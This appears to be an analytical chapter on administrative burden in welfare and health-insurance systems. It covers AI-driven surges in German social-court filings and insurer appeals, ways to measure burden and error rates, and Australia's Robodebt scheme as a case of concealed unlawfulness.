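German social courts hear disputes over benefits, and claimants pay no court fee. Someone who can't wait for a full hearing can file an urgent application asking a judge to order payment in the meantime. *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut* (Sell, 2026) reports figures from two claimants' groups and a lawyers' association on cases against Jobcenters, the offices that pay basic income support. In the first seven months of 2026, lawsuits rose by about 19% from a year earlier and urgent applications by 125%. In August the president of the Federal Social Court warned in an interview that AI-driven urgent cases could block the courts (Rath,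 2026, *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht*).

The president of the social court in Duisburg attributed a jump in urgent cases in late 2025 largely to claimants' use of AI. Sozialgericht Gelsenkirchen's *Pressemappe 2026* (2026) explains that such estimates rest on judges' experience, because filings are seldom labelled as AI-assisted. The claimants' groups instead blame harsher decisions by the Jobcenters. Both explanations may be right, since a harsh decision gives someone a reason to go to court and AI makes it easier to do so.

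Many of these claimants have a valid case. In 2025 about a third of completed lawsuits against Jobcenters led to at least a partial correction. At the earlier objection stage, where the office reviews its own decision, half of the successful objections succeeded because of the office's mistakes or omissions. If courts received fewer of these cases, more of those errors would go uncorrected.

Evidence from Saxony is less encouraging about the additional cases. Claimants won at least something in 24.4% of the urgent cases that judges decided by order in 2025, down from 26.1% in 2024. Medienservice Sachsen's *Steigende Verfahrenszahlen an den Gerichten der Sächsischen Sozialgerichtsbarkeit* reports that new cases of all kinds grew by 8.2%. If urgent cases had grown at that rate and every extra one had failed, the success rate would have fallen to about 24.1%, close to the actual figure. But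 the rate also changes for other reasons (it was 37.3% in 2022), so one year's change can't settle whether the additional cases were weaker.

The work per case is a problem. NRV (2026), an association of judges, points out that courts must examine AI-written arguments carefully even when they are irrelevant or invented, and that other claimants may wait longer as a result. Some filings run to more than 4,000 pages. Yet Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026) shows that the average case there took 13.65 months in 2025, down from 14.8 the year before, while the backlog grew by 4.4%. The courts also used to be busier. VdK (2026), an association that represents pensioners and benefit recipients, calculates that new social court cases fell by 182,099 between 2010 and 2024.

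### Appeals against insurers

Patients can also use AI to appeal an insurer's refusals, as Semuels (2026) explained in Time magazine in *How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials*. Software makes the appeal letter nearly effortless to write, but the patient still needs the medical records and may have to wait for treatment.

More appeals make wrongful refusals less profitable, but not necessarily unprofitable. In the earlier example of 100 wrongly refused treatments, the insurer gained $179,000 when ten patients appealed and won. If AI led 50 patients to appeal and all of them won, the insurer would still gain $95,000. The insurer could also automate its handling of appeals. If software cut the cost of each appeal from $100 to $10, the insurer would lose money only if more than 99.5% of patients appealed and won, up from 95%.

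A high success rate for an AI appeal tool would not show that the tool works. Most appeals against refusals made by algorithms already succeed, according to the Stanford scholars mentioned earlier, and a company that sells such a tool can choose which cases to count. A fair test would randomly offer the tool to some patients with refused claims and compare how many in each group got their treatment. This would also capture what may be the tool's main benefit, getting people to appeal who otherwise would not.

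When doctors and insurers both automate, they can exchange more messages without settling anything. *Why AI may be making your administrative burden worse* (Shryock, 2026) describes a report by the Peterson Health Technology Institute, whose workshop participants spoke of "bot wars" over prior authorization. Each round costs the doctor's side $20 to $30 and the insurer $40 to $50. If software halved those costs but tripled the number of rounds, the total cost would rise by half. The participants were describing their own experience, which doesn't show how common these exchanges are.

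The cause they describe is plausible, though. Four large insurers require approval for more than 5,000 procedure codes between them, but only 3% of those codes need it from all four, and insurers don't publish everything they want to see. A doctor's software therefore has to guess what to include, and the doctor learns that a guess was wrong when the insurer refuses again. A pilot by Optum Rx, which manages drug benefits, and the Cleveland Clinic avoided much of this by checking requests while the patient was still in the room. Appeals fell by 88% and denials for missing information by 68%. Caroline Pearson, the institute's executive director, thinks such pilots are still a long way from working nationally, partly because insurers' medical policies differ.

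### From cheap claims to new hurdles

*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee et al., 2026) calls the overload of letters to agencies "congested bureaucracy". Writing to an agency used to take enough effort that its staff could keep up with the letters. Once a letter takes almost no effort, each person does better by sending more, and everyone then waits longer. The agency often has a legal duty to answer. It can use AI to sort the letters, but then sorting errors affect who gets heard. It may prefer to deter letters again with fees or more complicated procedures.

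Schmitz and colleagues found that governments responded explicitly to AI-driven demand in 56% of the cases they studied. Governments added friction in 14 cases and introduced their own AI tools in 21, usually for a single step such as summarizing public comments. Schmitz and colleagues expect friction to be effective and worry that it will become the default, because an agency can introduce a fee much faster than it can redesign a service.

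Australia's government considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests, citing a wave of AI-generated requests. Schmitz and colleagues list these fees among the responses that appear effective, but elsewhere describe the fees only as under consideration, so the example doesn't show that fees work. Such requests matter to benefit claimants, who may be able to use them to get the file behind a refusal.

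Germany may be next, as state justice ministers called in November 2026 for measures against AI-generated urgent applications, possibly including a "protective fee", taz reported. The idea is still being examined, according to *Justizministerkonferenz 2026* (Schebitz, 2026). A fee meant to reduce claims would be a deliberate burden, although ministers could fairly reply that an overloaded court also harms people with urgent needs. But people who file urgent applications often say they have nothing to live on, so they are the least able to pay. If a fee deterred strong and weak cases equally, about one in four of the people it deterred in Saxony would have won something.

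An agency might also require people to come in person, since software can't attend an appointment. But when American disability offices closed, the people who stopped applying were more likely than average to qualify. Identity checks also shut out some eligible people, but Schmitz and colleagues recommend digital identity systems because an agency that knows who is applying can limit the number of claims per person and fill in what it already has on file. Identity checks are probably the least harmful kind of friction if there is a staffed office for people who fail them.

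All these hurdles also apply to people who never used AI. A claimant who writes a letter by hand would pay the same fee as one who had software write it, and would still have to do the writing. Poor claimants could end up worse off than before AI if they lack good tools and face hurdles designed for people who have them.

Banning AI agents would not protect poorer claimants. Jordan, in *Agents for the few, queues for the many*, argues that richer people would keep using agents that pass as their owners, much as accountants already log in to tax websites with their clients' credentials. Jordan proposes an "agent power of attorney" to let people authorize approved software to act for them, along with a free public version, but concedes that the approved list could fill up with bad tools while people with money went elsewhere.

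### Limits that people can see

mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* starts from the point that friction was always a form of rationing, and nobody had to defend the criteria. The British civic technology group wants institutions that reach a real limit to state whom they will put first and why. Britain's information regulator, for example, gives priority to complaints with a wider public benefit. The British Academy, which funds research, chooses partly at random among applications above a certain score, which saves everyone the work of competing over small differences.

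mySociety also wants one person's request to help others. It runs a website that publishes freedom of information requests and the answers, so that the next person may not have to ask. An application for a benefit can't work this way, because each person needs their own payment. Appeals sometimes can. If a Jobcenter's mistake leads to hundreds of successful objections, correcting it for everyone would prevent the next hundred, and the office would find the pattern by keeping count of why it loses.

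Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, makes a more formal case for open limits. Reviewers' workload is the number of submissions multiplied by the time each one takes. If it grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers once delays overload by only 2.6 years. Naito would therefore cap the work admitted for review, measure each submission by features that a computer can count, such as pages and references, and make anything above the cap wait. The wait would attach to an identified person, so using software to write a thousand claims wouldn't shorten it.

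In Naito's simulations, this design delays overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening review alone, though the inputs are assumptions. Naito developed the design for patents, lawsuits and academic papers. Benefits differ because only so many people are eligible, so the number of first applications can't grow forever, and an agency that hired enough staff could catch up. Repeated appeals and very long filings are closer to the problem Naito describes.

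Waiting would be a bad way to ration urgent applications, because the people who file them can't wait. A page allowance would suit the social courts better. Each person could file a set number of pages at normal speed, with a clerk to help anyone who needed more, and only the excess would wait. This resembles the assisted digital access that the NRV judges have proposed. Courts can already act against extreme cases. beck-aktuell's *Mein Justizpostfach* (2026) reports that a Berlin court stopped one man's filings after he had sent more than 180,000 pages through the justice system's online mailbox. A fee would have charged him no more per application than someone who sent a two-page letter, whereas a page allowance would have delayed his excess pages and left the letter unaffected.

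## How to measure a burden

A court can enforce a page allowance because a computer can count pages. Administrative burden is harder to measure because it also includes learning the rules, waiting for an answer and worrying about it. Institutions and researchers therefore rely on partial measures. An institution can usually find a measure that makes it look good, so it matters what each one leaves out.

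### Hours and steps

Before an American federal agency can use a form, it has to estimate how much of the public's time the form will take. The Congressional Research Service's *Burden and the Paperwork Reduction Act* (2024) gives the formula as the number of respondents × the number of responses per year × the average time per response. The government expects almost 169 million individual income tax returns in 2026, at about 12 hours each, or roughly 2.1 billion hours, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Americans to Spend 11.6 Billion Hours Completing Federal Compliance Forms* (2026). The article also reports that Treasury forms account for 62% of the time spent on all federal forms.

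A total that large is nearly useless for spotting a new burden in a benefit program. If ten million recipients each spent an extra hour a year on paperwork, the total would rise by less than 0.1%. GAO once found that a single agency request had overstated its paperwork time by more than 12 million hours, more than that entire increase. Agencies base their estimates mostly on data they already have, and may use professional judgment where they have none. Few members of the public comment on the estimates.

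The Office of Management and Budget, which approves the forms, considers the estimates more reliable for tracking changes than for measuring absolute amounts. But even the changes can mislead, because the formula counts only people who respond. Suppose 100,000 people fill in a one-hour form, for a recorded burden of 100,000 hours. The agency then lengthens the form to an hour and a half, and 40,000 people give up. The other 60,000 spend 90,000 hours on it, so the recorded burden falls by 10%.

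The law's definition of burden covers reading instructions, searching for records, and completing and sending the form. It doesn't mention waiting on the phone, which took Mary Holmes more than three and a half hours over two days in Missouri. In 2022 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies that run benefit programs to include learning and psychological costs as well, and warned that their estimates might rise as a result. An agency can therefore appear to be imposing more burden because it has started to measure it more fully.

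Some governments measure the burden of one service at a time, in what they call a sludge audit. *Making government easier by eliminating ‘sludge’*, from the Behavioural Insights Unit of the Australian state of New South Wales, describes a method in which auditors list every step a person must take, record how much time and money each one takes, and then rate each step on scales of how easy it is. In one trial, a department cut the time residents needed to order a free tree by 73%, and the unit valued the saving at $213 per order. At $40 an hour, that would be more than five hours per order, so the auditors presumably either counted a lot of time that people wouldn't think of as paperwork or put a high price on it.

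Auditors also learn why the steps are there. Alex Galassi, a manager at the unit, which has worked on more than 110 audits, said in a talk that agencies sometimes make a form really difficult to complete to keep out people who might not be eligible. Galassi argued that this just makes the process harder for everyone (Australian Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, *System wide regulatory and customer transformation*).

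OECD OPSI's *Fixing frictions* describes audits by 16 governments in 14 countries, and advises auditors to allow for people who take different routes through a service or go back a step. The OECD defines sludge as "unjustified frictions", so auditors have to decide which frictions are justified, and an auditor who believes a useless check is justified will leave it alone. The audits are also voluntary, and an insurer that profits from a burden has little reason to look for it.

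### Where people drop out

An agency with an online application can count how many people reach each step. The drop-out rate at a step is the share of people who reach it but don't complete it. The table follows 1,000 people, all eligible for an invented program.

| Step | People who complete it | Drop-out |
|---|---|---|
| Start an application | 700 | 30% |
| Pass the identity check | 630 | 10% |
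| Send every document | 504 | 20% |
| Complete the interview | 480 | 5% |
| Receive the benefit | 450 | 6% |

The agency would probably work on the documents step first, since it has the highest drop-out in the agency's records. The largest loss happened earlier, among the 300 people who never started an application and aren't in those records.

Removing a step gets the benefit to fewer people than the step stopped. If the agency dropped the identity check, the 70 people stopped there would go on to the documents and the interview, and 50 of them would get the benefit if they did as well as everyone else. They might do worse, because someone who can't pass an identity check may also struggle to produce a pay slip.

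Real records include ineligible people too. Some of them stop because a question on the form made it clear that they don't qualify, which is a good result. Other applicants stop online and finish by phone, so website records can wrongly count them as having dropped out. Some people leave a program in any month, so the useful measure for a repeated check is the extra drop-out when it falls due. Among eligible households in California's SNAP program, drop-out was 9.5 percentage points higher in a reporting month than in an ordinary one.

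### Take-up and procedural denials

Take-up also counts the people who never applied, so in the invented program it is 45%. *Administrative Burdens and Economic Insecurity Among Black, Latino, and White Families* (Parolin, Cross and O'Brien, 2023) uses the share who go without benefits as a measure of a program's whole burden. The study used American survey data from 1990 to 2019 to follow low-income families in which someone had lost a job. By this measure, burdens fell in SNAP and rose in unemployment insurance and Temporary Assistance for Needy Families, the main cash welfare program.

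The numbers of eligible people and recipients are both hard to measure. Surveys don't ask about everything that determines eligibility, so researchers have to infer who qualifies, and some recipients don't report their benefits. If 1,000 people are eligible and 700 receive a benefit, take-up is 70%, but if a tenth of the recipients don't report it, the survey shows 63%. Parolin and colleagues found that burdens generally widened the gap between white families and Black and Latino families in the share of lost income that benefits replaced, but the result was sensitive to how they corrected for underreporting.

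An eligible person who decides that a small benefit isn't worth the trouble is also counted as burdened, on the grounds that automatic enrollment would have removed the trouble. That is reasonable if every eligible person ought to be paid, but it makes take-up a poor guide to how burdensome any particular form is.

Procedural denials are a more direct measure of the paperwork burden. Agencies usually report them as a share of all the people they removed, which can make a state look worse even when it removes fewer people over paperwork. Suppose two states each have 1,000 people due for renewal. The first removes 100, 50 of them for missed steps, and the second removes 40, 30 of them for missed steps. The procedural share is 50% in the first state and 75% in the second, although the first removed 5% of its recipients for missed steps and the second only 3%. Dividing by the number of people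 due for renewal avoids this problem.

The count also depends on the reasons that officials or software record. "Failure to complete interview" covers an applicant who forgot about the call as well as one who rang ten times and couldn't get through. An agency can tell them apart only if its phone system records the calls it turned away.

### Time to decision

Agencies often publish the share of applications they decide by a deadline. New Mexico's goal for SNAP is 95%, according to the New Mexico Health Care Authority's *Quality Control Review Findings*. The measure is useful because delay hurts people who are short of money, but, as in the WISeR pilot, an institution can meet its deadline by refusing requests. A resubmitted request is usually timed as a new one, so a patient's seven-week wait may be recorded as several prompt decisions.

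Heritage NSW, which issues permits for work on historic sites, delivered 40% of its permits on time in 2022 and met its 90% target in 2024. Elizabeth Owers, its acting executive director, said in the same talk as Galassi that this "really wasn't telling the full story", because delays, frustration and staff burnout continued. The agency then audited its services from the applicant's side.

A better measure for benefits would count the time from a person's first contact to the first payment, including time spent contesting refusals that the agency later reverses, and would include cases that are still open. An average of finished cases leaves out the people who have been waiting longest. If an agency closes 90 easy cases in 10 days each and leaves 10 hard ones open for a year, its average for finished cases is 10 days.

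### Stress and stigma

Researchers survey applicants to measure what a process feels like, because hours and dates don't show this. A short survey might have one question for each part of administrative burden: how hard it was to find out about the program, how hard the paperwork was and how frustrated the person felt. Averaging the answers gives a score that an agency can compare from year to year. The survey works best straight after an application, because people are bad at predicting how they would cope with a form they haven't filled in.

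Measuring stigma takes more questions. In *Stigma and the Social Safety Net*, Lasky-Fink, Linos and Wallace (2026) gave 49 statements to national samples of Americans and used the pattern of answers to choose 15. People rate their agreement with each on a seven-point scale. The statements cover what people think of recipients, how ashamed they would be to receive the benefit themselves, how they expect others to see them, and how they expect officials to treat them.

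Shame had the strongest link to whether people said they would apply. Among people on low incomes, someone whose shame score was one standard deviation above average (roughly the top sixth) was 18.8 percentage points less likely than an average respondent to say they would. This is a correlation with stated intentions, not actual applications. Those intentions roughly matched real differences in take-up between programs, though not for cash welfare.

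In a separate experiment with 4,000 people, the researchers varied the design of benefit programs to see what caused stigma. Wider eligibility reduced it, but unrestricted cash and lighter requirements increased it. An agency that removes a check may therefore reduce compliance costs but increase stigma, and measuring only one would miss the tradeoff.

Surveys can also understate burden. For *Experiences of Administrative Burden in Context* (2025), Baekgaard, Martin and Petersen asked about 10,000 people in Britain, Denmark, Mexico, South Korea and the United States how much time they spent on administrative tasks and how the tasks felt. Respondents reported more positive feelings than negative ones, especially about health and care, which is a reason not to assume that every form causes distress. But the respondents came from online survey panels, so they were probably more comfortable with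 forms and websites than many claimants are.

### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

None of these measures shows whether a refusal was right. People often use the reversal rate for this, but it can be very different from the share of refusals that were wrong. Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 refusals, patients appeal 10, and the insurer overturns 8. The reversal rate is 80%. If the appeal decisions were correct, 8 refusals were wrong and 2 were right, but nobody has reviewed the other 990, so the share of all refusals that were wrong could be anything from 0.8% to 99.8%.

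To narrow this down, someone has to review refusals that nobody appealed. Suppose independent reviewers take 200 of the 1,000 at random and find that 40 were wrong, for an estimated error rate of 20%. The margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points either way, using the usual formula 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n), where p is the share found wrong and n is the number reviewed. (The true margin is slightly smaller here, because the sample is a fifth of all the refusals.) The sample has to be random, because reviewing 200 refusals that patients complained about would bring back the original problem.

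An insurer can have 80% of its appealed refusals reversed even if only 20% of all its refusals were wrong. Suppose it refuses 1,000 patients, 200 of them wrongly, and that 8 of those 200 appeal, along with 2 of the 800 who were correctly refused. The wrongly refused patients are then 16 times as likely to appeal (4% compared with 0.25%), and reviewers who decide each case correctly will reverse 8 of the 10 appealed refusals. If language models led all 1,000 patients to appeal, the reversal rate would fall to 20% without any change in how the insurer made its first decisions. A falling reversal rate is therefore weak evidence that an institution has improved, especially now that language models can help more people appeal.

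The inspector general of the U.S. health department did a review of this kind. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* randomly sampled 250 refused prior authorization requests and 250 refused payments from one week in June 2019, at 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers. Coding experts read the files, and physicians examined the medical records where necessary. Of the refused requests, 13% met Medicare's coverage rules. Of the refused payments, 18% met both Medicare's rules and the insurer's own. JD Supra, a legal news site, noted that the inspector general had earlier found that these insurers overturned about 75% of appealed refusals. The overturn rate and the sample cover different years, but a gap that wide comes mostly from differences in who appeals.

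The review also found causes, which a count of appeals rarely reveals. Some insurers required things that Medicare's rules don't mention, such as an X-ray before a more advanced scan. Some refused for lack of documents when the records already on file were enough. Most wrongly refused payments came from human error, such as an overlooked document, or from badly programmed software. The 13% figure is the share of refusals that were wrong, so it leaves out requests that doctors never made.

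SNAP has a regular version of this check, the case and procedural error rate, in which reviewers re-examine a sample of cases where a state refused, suspended or ended benefits. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* reports a national rate of 44.5% in fiscal year 2023, up from 23% in 2016. Reviewers check whether the decision was right, whether the state followed the procedure, whether the notice was accurate and clear, and whether everything happened on time, so a correct refusal with a badly worded letter counts as an error. The decision was wrong in 17% of cases, and in another 2% reviewers didn't have enough information to tell.

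The rate covers only cases in which the state refused or stopped benefits, and it counts faulty letters and late notices as errors. A rate above 50% therefore doesn't mean that a state wrongly refused or cut off more than half of its eligible applicants and recipients, as the anti-hunger group FRAC (2026) reads it. FRAC is right, though, that the measure has a serious gap, because reviewers treat a refusal as proper when the applicant couldn't get through to a caseworker for the interview. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025) gives Missouri a rate of 22.22% for fiscal year 2024, about half the national 43.81%. Callers to Missouri's interview line were still struggling to get through that year. The state's low rate may have other causes, but a review that accepted refusals like Holmes's would have lowered it.

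The program's better-known figure, the payment error rate, doesn't cover refusals. It counts only benefits that states paid in the wrong amount, so a state that refused everyone would have an error rate of zero. The rate was 10.62% for fiscal year 2025, according to USDA (2026).

### Isolating the effect of a burden

When claims fall after an agency introduces a check, the cause may be something else, such as rising wages or the expansion of a neighboring program. To tell whether the check caused the fall, researchers need to compare the people who face it with a group who don't but are otherwise alike.

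Random assignment is the surest way to get a comparison group. The Pennsylvania SNAP letters and the Indonesian registration sites were assigned at random, and Medicare's random assignment of low-income patients to drug plans created a similar, unplanned experiment. An agency whose software decides whom to check can easily run such a trial by exempting a random tenth of recipients from checks for a year, then comparing how many in each group are still enrolled. Exempting people from a check is also easier to defend than imposing a new one at random.

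When a check starts in different places at different times, researchers can compare how enrollment changes in each. Suppose enrollment falls from 80% to 70% in counties that introduce a check and from 78% to 75% in counties that haven't yet. The estimated effect is 10 − 3, or 7 percentage points. This assumes that enrollment would have changed by the same amount everywhere without the check. If a state starts with the counties where jobs are plentiful, more people there would have left the program anyway, and the estimate is too high. Researchers test the assumption by checking whether enrollment followed similar trends in both groups beforehand. The studies of disability office closures and of SNAP's work rule both relied on staggered timing.

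A cut-off comparison works where a rule changes at a sharp line, such as an age or a date. People just on either side of the line are nearly alike, so a sudden difference between them is probably due to the rule. Unrath used a date, comparing households that joined SNAP just before and just after the last quarterly report. But the result applies only to people near the line, and a 49-year-old may cope with a work requirement differently from a 20-year-old.

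All these designs can show how many people a check removes. To judge whether the check is worth having, the researcher also needs to know how many of those people were eligible, which takes wage records or a random review of the closed cases.

### What an automated system should log

Software can record what a welfare office never wrote down, as long as someone decides in advance what to keep. The simplest measure is the number of checks per claimant. The average isn't enough, because an average of one could mean that every claimant was checked once or that one in ten was checked ten times. The agency should also count the checks on people it eventually found eligible, since those checks burdened claimants without screening anyone out.

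Where a person has to confirm the software's recommendations, the log should include how long each confirmation took. A reviewer who confirms 400 refusals in an eight-hour day spends at most 72 seconds on each, on average. That may be enough to check that a request lacks a signature, but not to review a file of medical notes. The time is a crude measure because a file can be open while nobody reads it, but a median of a few seconds would be hard to reconcile with careful review.

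The share of recommendations that reviewers override is ambiguous by itself. If they override 1%, the software may be very good or the reviewers may be agreeing without looking. An institution can tell the difference by giving reviewers some cases without the recommendation. If they disagree with the software much more often in those cases, the recommendation is influencing them. The WISeR physicians in Texas approved more than half of the requests that had failed at first, so they were probably examining the requests themselves.

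A log of threshold changes should record the date, the old and new settings, the person who made the change and the reason. Without such a log, nobody can tell whether refusals jumped because the claims changed or because the software's settings did.

Finally, the institution needs to count, for each group, how many people the system flagged, how many of those flags were wrong, and how many people lost a payment. Amsterdam discovered the new bias in its corrected model only because it had counted these outcomes. Many agencies don't have the data to do this, and asking every claimant about ethnicity or disability would add to the burden and might frighten some people out of claiming. Asking a random sample of claimants, separately from their claims, would usually be enough.

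Detailed logs could also help an institution aim its checks at people who give up easily. The people who measure the burden should therefore be able to use the logs, but the people who set the checks should not see the names in them.

### Software that looks for burdens

AI can also search the rules. Stanford HAI's *How AI is Helping States Cut Through Decades of Red Tape* (2026) describes a tool that identified fees, commissions and reporting requirements in 500 million words of law from all 50 American states. The researchers first tested it with San Francisco's city attorney, and the city then passed legislation that streamlined more than a third of its reporting requirements. In California, reporting requirements grew by 400% between 2000 and 2025, and agencies may never have completed 30% of the ongoing ones. One report took 3,500 hours of staff time and cost over $870,000. New York's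 governor ordered a review of outdated rules in July 2026, using the tool's results.

Most of the requirements the tool found burden officials, not claimants. Removing them could free staff to answer the phone, though nobody has shown that it does. The same method could search benefit rules for every document they demand and list the ones that another agency already holds. It would still miss burdens that aren't in the law, such as the cap on Missouri's phone queue. The tool also can't identify which requirements are worth keeping, and the researchers note that some reports take a few hours to produce and attract thousands of readers.

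Trying to use a service can reveal burdens that a search of the rules would miss. During Heritage NSW's audits, a staff member tried to nominate a site for the state's heritage register and found the process almost impossible to follow. An agency could run such tests at scale by having language models act as claimants with invented circumstances, such as two jobs or a recent change of name, and recording where each application stalls. The tests would also show inconsistent decisions if simulated claimants with the same facts got different answers. But people get tired and lose documents such as birth certificates, so they may still fail to complete a process that a language model completes easily.

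### People who never applied

These records all miss people who never started an application. The 300 such people in the invented program do not appear in its drop-out figures, procedural denials, waiting times or appeals, and a survey of applicants won't reach them either. They lower the take-up rate, but that rate doesn't show who they are or why they didn't apply.

Some surveys reach beyond applicants. *Development of a scale to measure perceived administrative burden* presents questions for the general public, including people who have never dealt with the program they are rating. The answers can show that people believe applying is hopeless, which may be enough to stop them, but not whether they are right. Agencies can also compare their rolls with tax or wage records to find people who seem to qualify but haven't claimed, though those records probably miss some of the people the agency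 most needs to find.

In health insurance, patients missing from the records may never have known they had something to claim. A doctor tired of filling in requests for a certain drug may stop prescribing it. The insurer then receives fewer requests and issues fewer refusals, and a random review of those refusals would find nothing wrong with them.

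## How to show that a burden was intended

Whether a burden is deliberate depends on what the people in charge wanted, and even a complete count of the people a check removes would not show that. Officials rarely write down their intentions, so investigators usually have to infer them from budgets, contracts, software settings and emails.

### Why effects are not enough

Four agencies could have identical take-up, procedural denials and reversal rates, yet each lose 10% of its eligible recipients at renewal for a different reason. One might have a twenty-year-old computer system that loses uploaded documents, and another might have too few people to answer the phone. A third might have tightened its rules after a gang stole payments, and the fourth might have made its form longer to save money.

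Outsiders can learn more by watching what happens when conditions change. If short staffing is the cause, losses should fall when the agency hires people. If old software is the cause, people who apply on paper should do better than people who apply online. If the agency's aim is to stop fraud, it should relax its checks where they find no fraud.

Evidence of intent is strong if it would turn up much more often where officials meant the burden than where they didn't. Suppose that one in five agencies with heavy losses intends them (odds of 1 to 4), and that 80% of those agencies and 40% of the others budget for savings from drop-out. Finding such a budget entry doubles the odds of intent to 1 to 2, which raises the probability from 20% to 33%. A memo that states the purpose is much rarer. If investigators would find one in 20% of the agencies that intended the losses and 1% of the others,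 finding it multiplies the original odds by 20, to 5 to 1, or a probability of 83%.

Not finding a memo only lowers the probability that the burden was intended from 20% to about 17%, because most guilty agencies wouldn't have one. Failure to find a memo therefore doesn't clear an agency.

### From weak evidence to strong

Budgeted savings from people dropping out of a program are weak evidence that a burden was intended, because forecasters have to predict a policy's effects whether or not anyone wants them. The Congressional Budget Office expects some people who meet Medicaid's work rule or are exempt from it to lose coverage, but the office has no stake in the outcome. The savings are stronger evidence if officials rejected, because it saved less, a version of the check that would drop fewer eligible people.

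Paying a contractor for refusals, as Medicare does in WISeR, gives the contractor a motive to refuse but is weak evidence that the agency intended the burden. Officials may believe that reviewers on a flat fee would approve everything and that audits will catch wrongful refusals. That explanation fails if the audits find many wrongful refusals and the agency renews the same pay formula.

An agency may also pursue errors in one direction only, recovering overpayments and ignoring underpayments. It can reply that the law requires it to recover overpayments, and that underpaid people have every reason to complain. It could once add that finding them was expensive. But if software compares wage records with benefits and finds 1,000 people paid too much and 400 paid too little, writing to the 400 costs almost nothing, so an agency that doesn't do it loses most of its excuse.

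Changes to a threshold are better evidence of intent if they follow a savings target. An agency may instead lower the score at which it stops payments because new data show that it was missing fraud. Reviewers can test this by randomly sampling cases between the old threshold and the new one. If nearly all those people were eligible, and the agency made the change the month after it fell short of its target, improving accuracy is a poor explanation for the change.

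An institution that keeps a burden in place after being warned about it knows what the burden is doing, but may not want the result. Repairs take time and money, and warnings can conflict. Missouri's phone queue continued for a year after a court ruled against it, probably because the state didn't want to pay for staff. Lack of money doesn't explain the delay when the repair is cheap, and no innocent explanation fits well when officials hide the warning.

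Internal documents that state a purpose are the strongest evidence, but investigators can misread them. A note may record a junior employee's idea or a question for a later meeting, like UnitedHealthcare's notes about flagging cases that might be appealed. A note is much stronger evidence if its author had the power to decide and the institution then did what it described. Even then, a vague note may be weaker evidence than a warning the institution concealed.

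### Robodebt

Australia's government used a scheme known as Robodebt from 2015 to 2019 to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. It is the best documented case of its kind because a royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, examined it. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's overview.

The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, had long compared the income recipients reported with what employers told the tax office. Each year staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases by hand. They checked the file, contacted the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, asked the employer for detailed pay records. Robodebt replaced most of this with a letter telling the person to go online and explain the difference.

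If the person didn't explain the discrepancy, the software spread the employer-reported pay evenly over the fortnights of the period, often a whole year. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no income. Their pay for the year was A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The software would count A$1,000 of undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights they were out of work and generate a demand for repayment. Australian law based benefits on what people actually earned in each fortnight, so this person owed nothing.

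Recipients had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips five years old, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months and some employers had closed. Former recipients often never saw the letter, because the department sent it to an old address or an online account they no longer checked. The department asked people to confirm the annual figure without warning them that the software would then average it, which could create a debt. The department added a 10% penalty, sent debt collectors after people who didn't respond, and could take their tax refunds.

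Murphy (2021), the judge who approved the first settlement, wrote in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, roughly A$4,100 each, and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes how mothers told the royal commission about children who had taken their own lives after receiving debt notices.

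### What officials were told

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015, Human Services officials told ministers in a paper that Social Services believed the law would have to change. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, agreed that the departments should develop the plan and work on the necessary changes.

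By early March the warning was gone. The proposal prepared for Cabinet did not mention averaging. It stated that no new law was needed and, falsely, that the way the department assessed income would not change. A Cabinet committee approved it on March 25.

Public criticism grew in late 2016, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, opened an inquiry. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully, and it continued. Meanwhile, tribunal members repeatedly rejected averaging in individual appeals. *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* (Neilson, 2023) recounts that in September 2017 the Social Services legal team asked for advice to justify the practice. In September 2019 the government's Solicitor-General advised that aspects of averaging broke the law. The government stopped raising debts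 on averaged income alone that November, five years after its lawyers' first warning.

### Who knew

When Murphy approved an A$112 million settlement in June 2021, on top of the refunds, he thought ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable. But he saw little evidence that they knew the scheme was unlawful. He wrote that a "stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy.

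The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) had far more evidence, including 958,000 government documents and 115 witnesses. Catherine Holmes, who led it, found "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of legal basis. She did not find it credible that anyone closely involved had believed the proposal no longer involved averaging, or no longer needed a new law, when the planned number of reviews was unchanged. In a sealed chapter, she referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission.

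The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate. It reversed that decision after its inspector found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest. Its *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. In 2015, Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had deliberately led Social Services officials to believe that the scheme would not use averaging. In 2017, Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The investigators cleared the other four, including Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, who had headed Human Services. They did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, because key admissions could not be used in a criminal court.

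Their account of what the others believed is less damning than Holmes's. Staff had long used averaging as a last resort when they couldn't get pay records, and two of the scheme's developers honestly thought the software was doing the same thing. Two Social Services officials who had wanted a new law changed their minds within weeks. Morrison had 51 proposals in a single budget submission and relied on his departments' assurance that no new law was needed. Both inquiries found that the proposal misled Cabinet, but they differ on how many people knew it.

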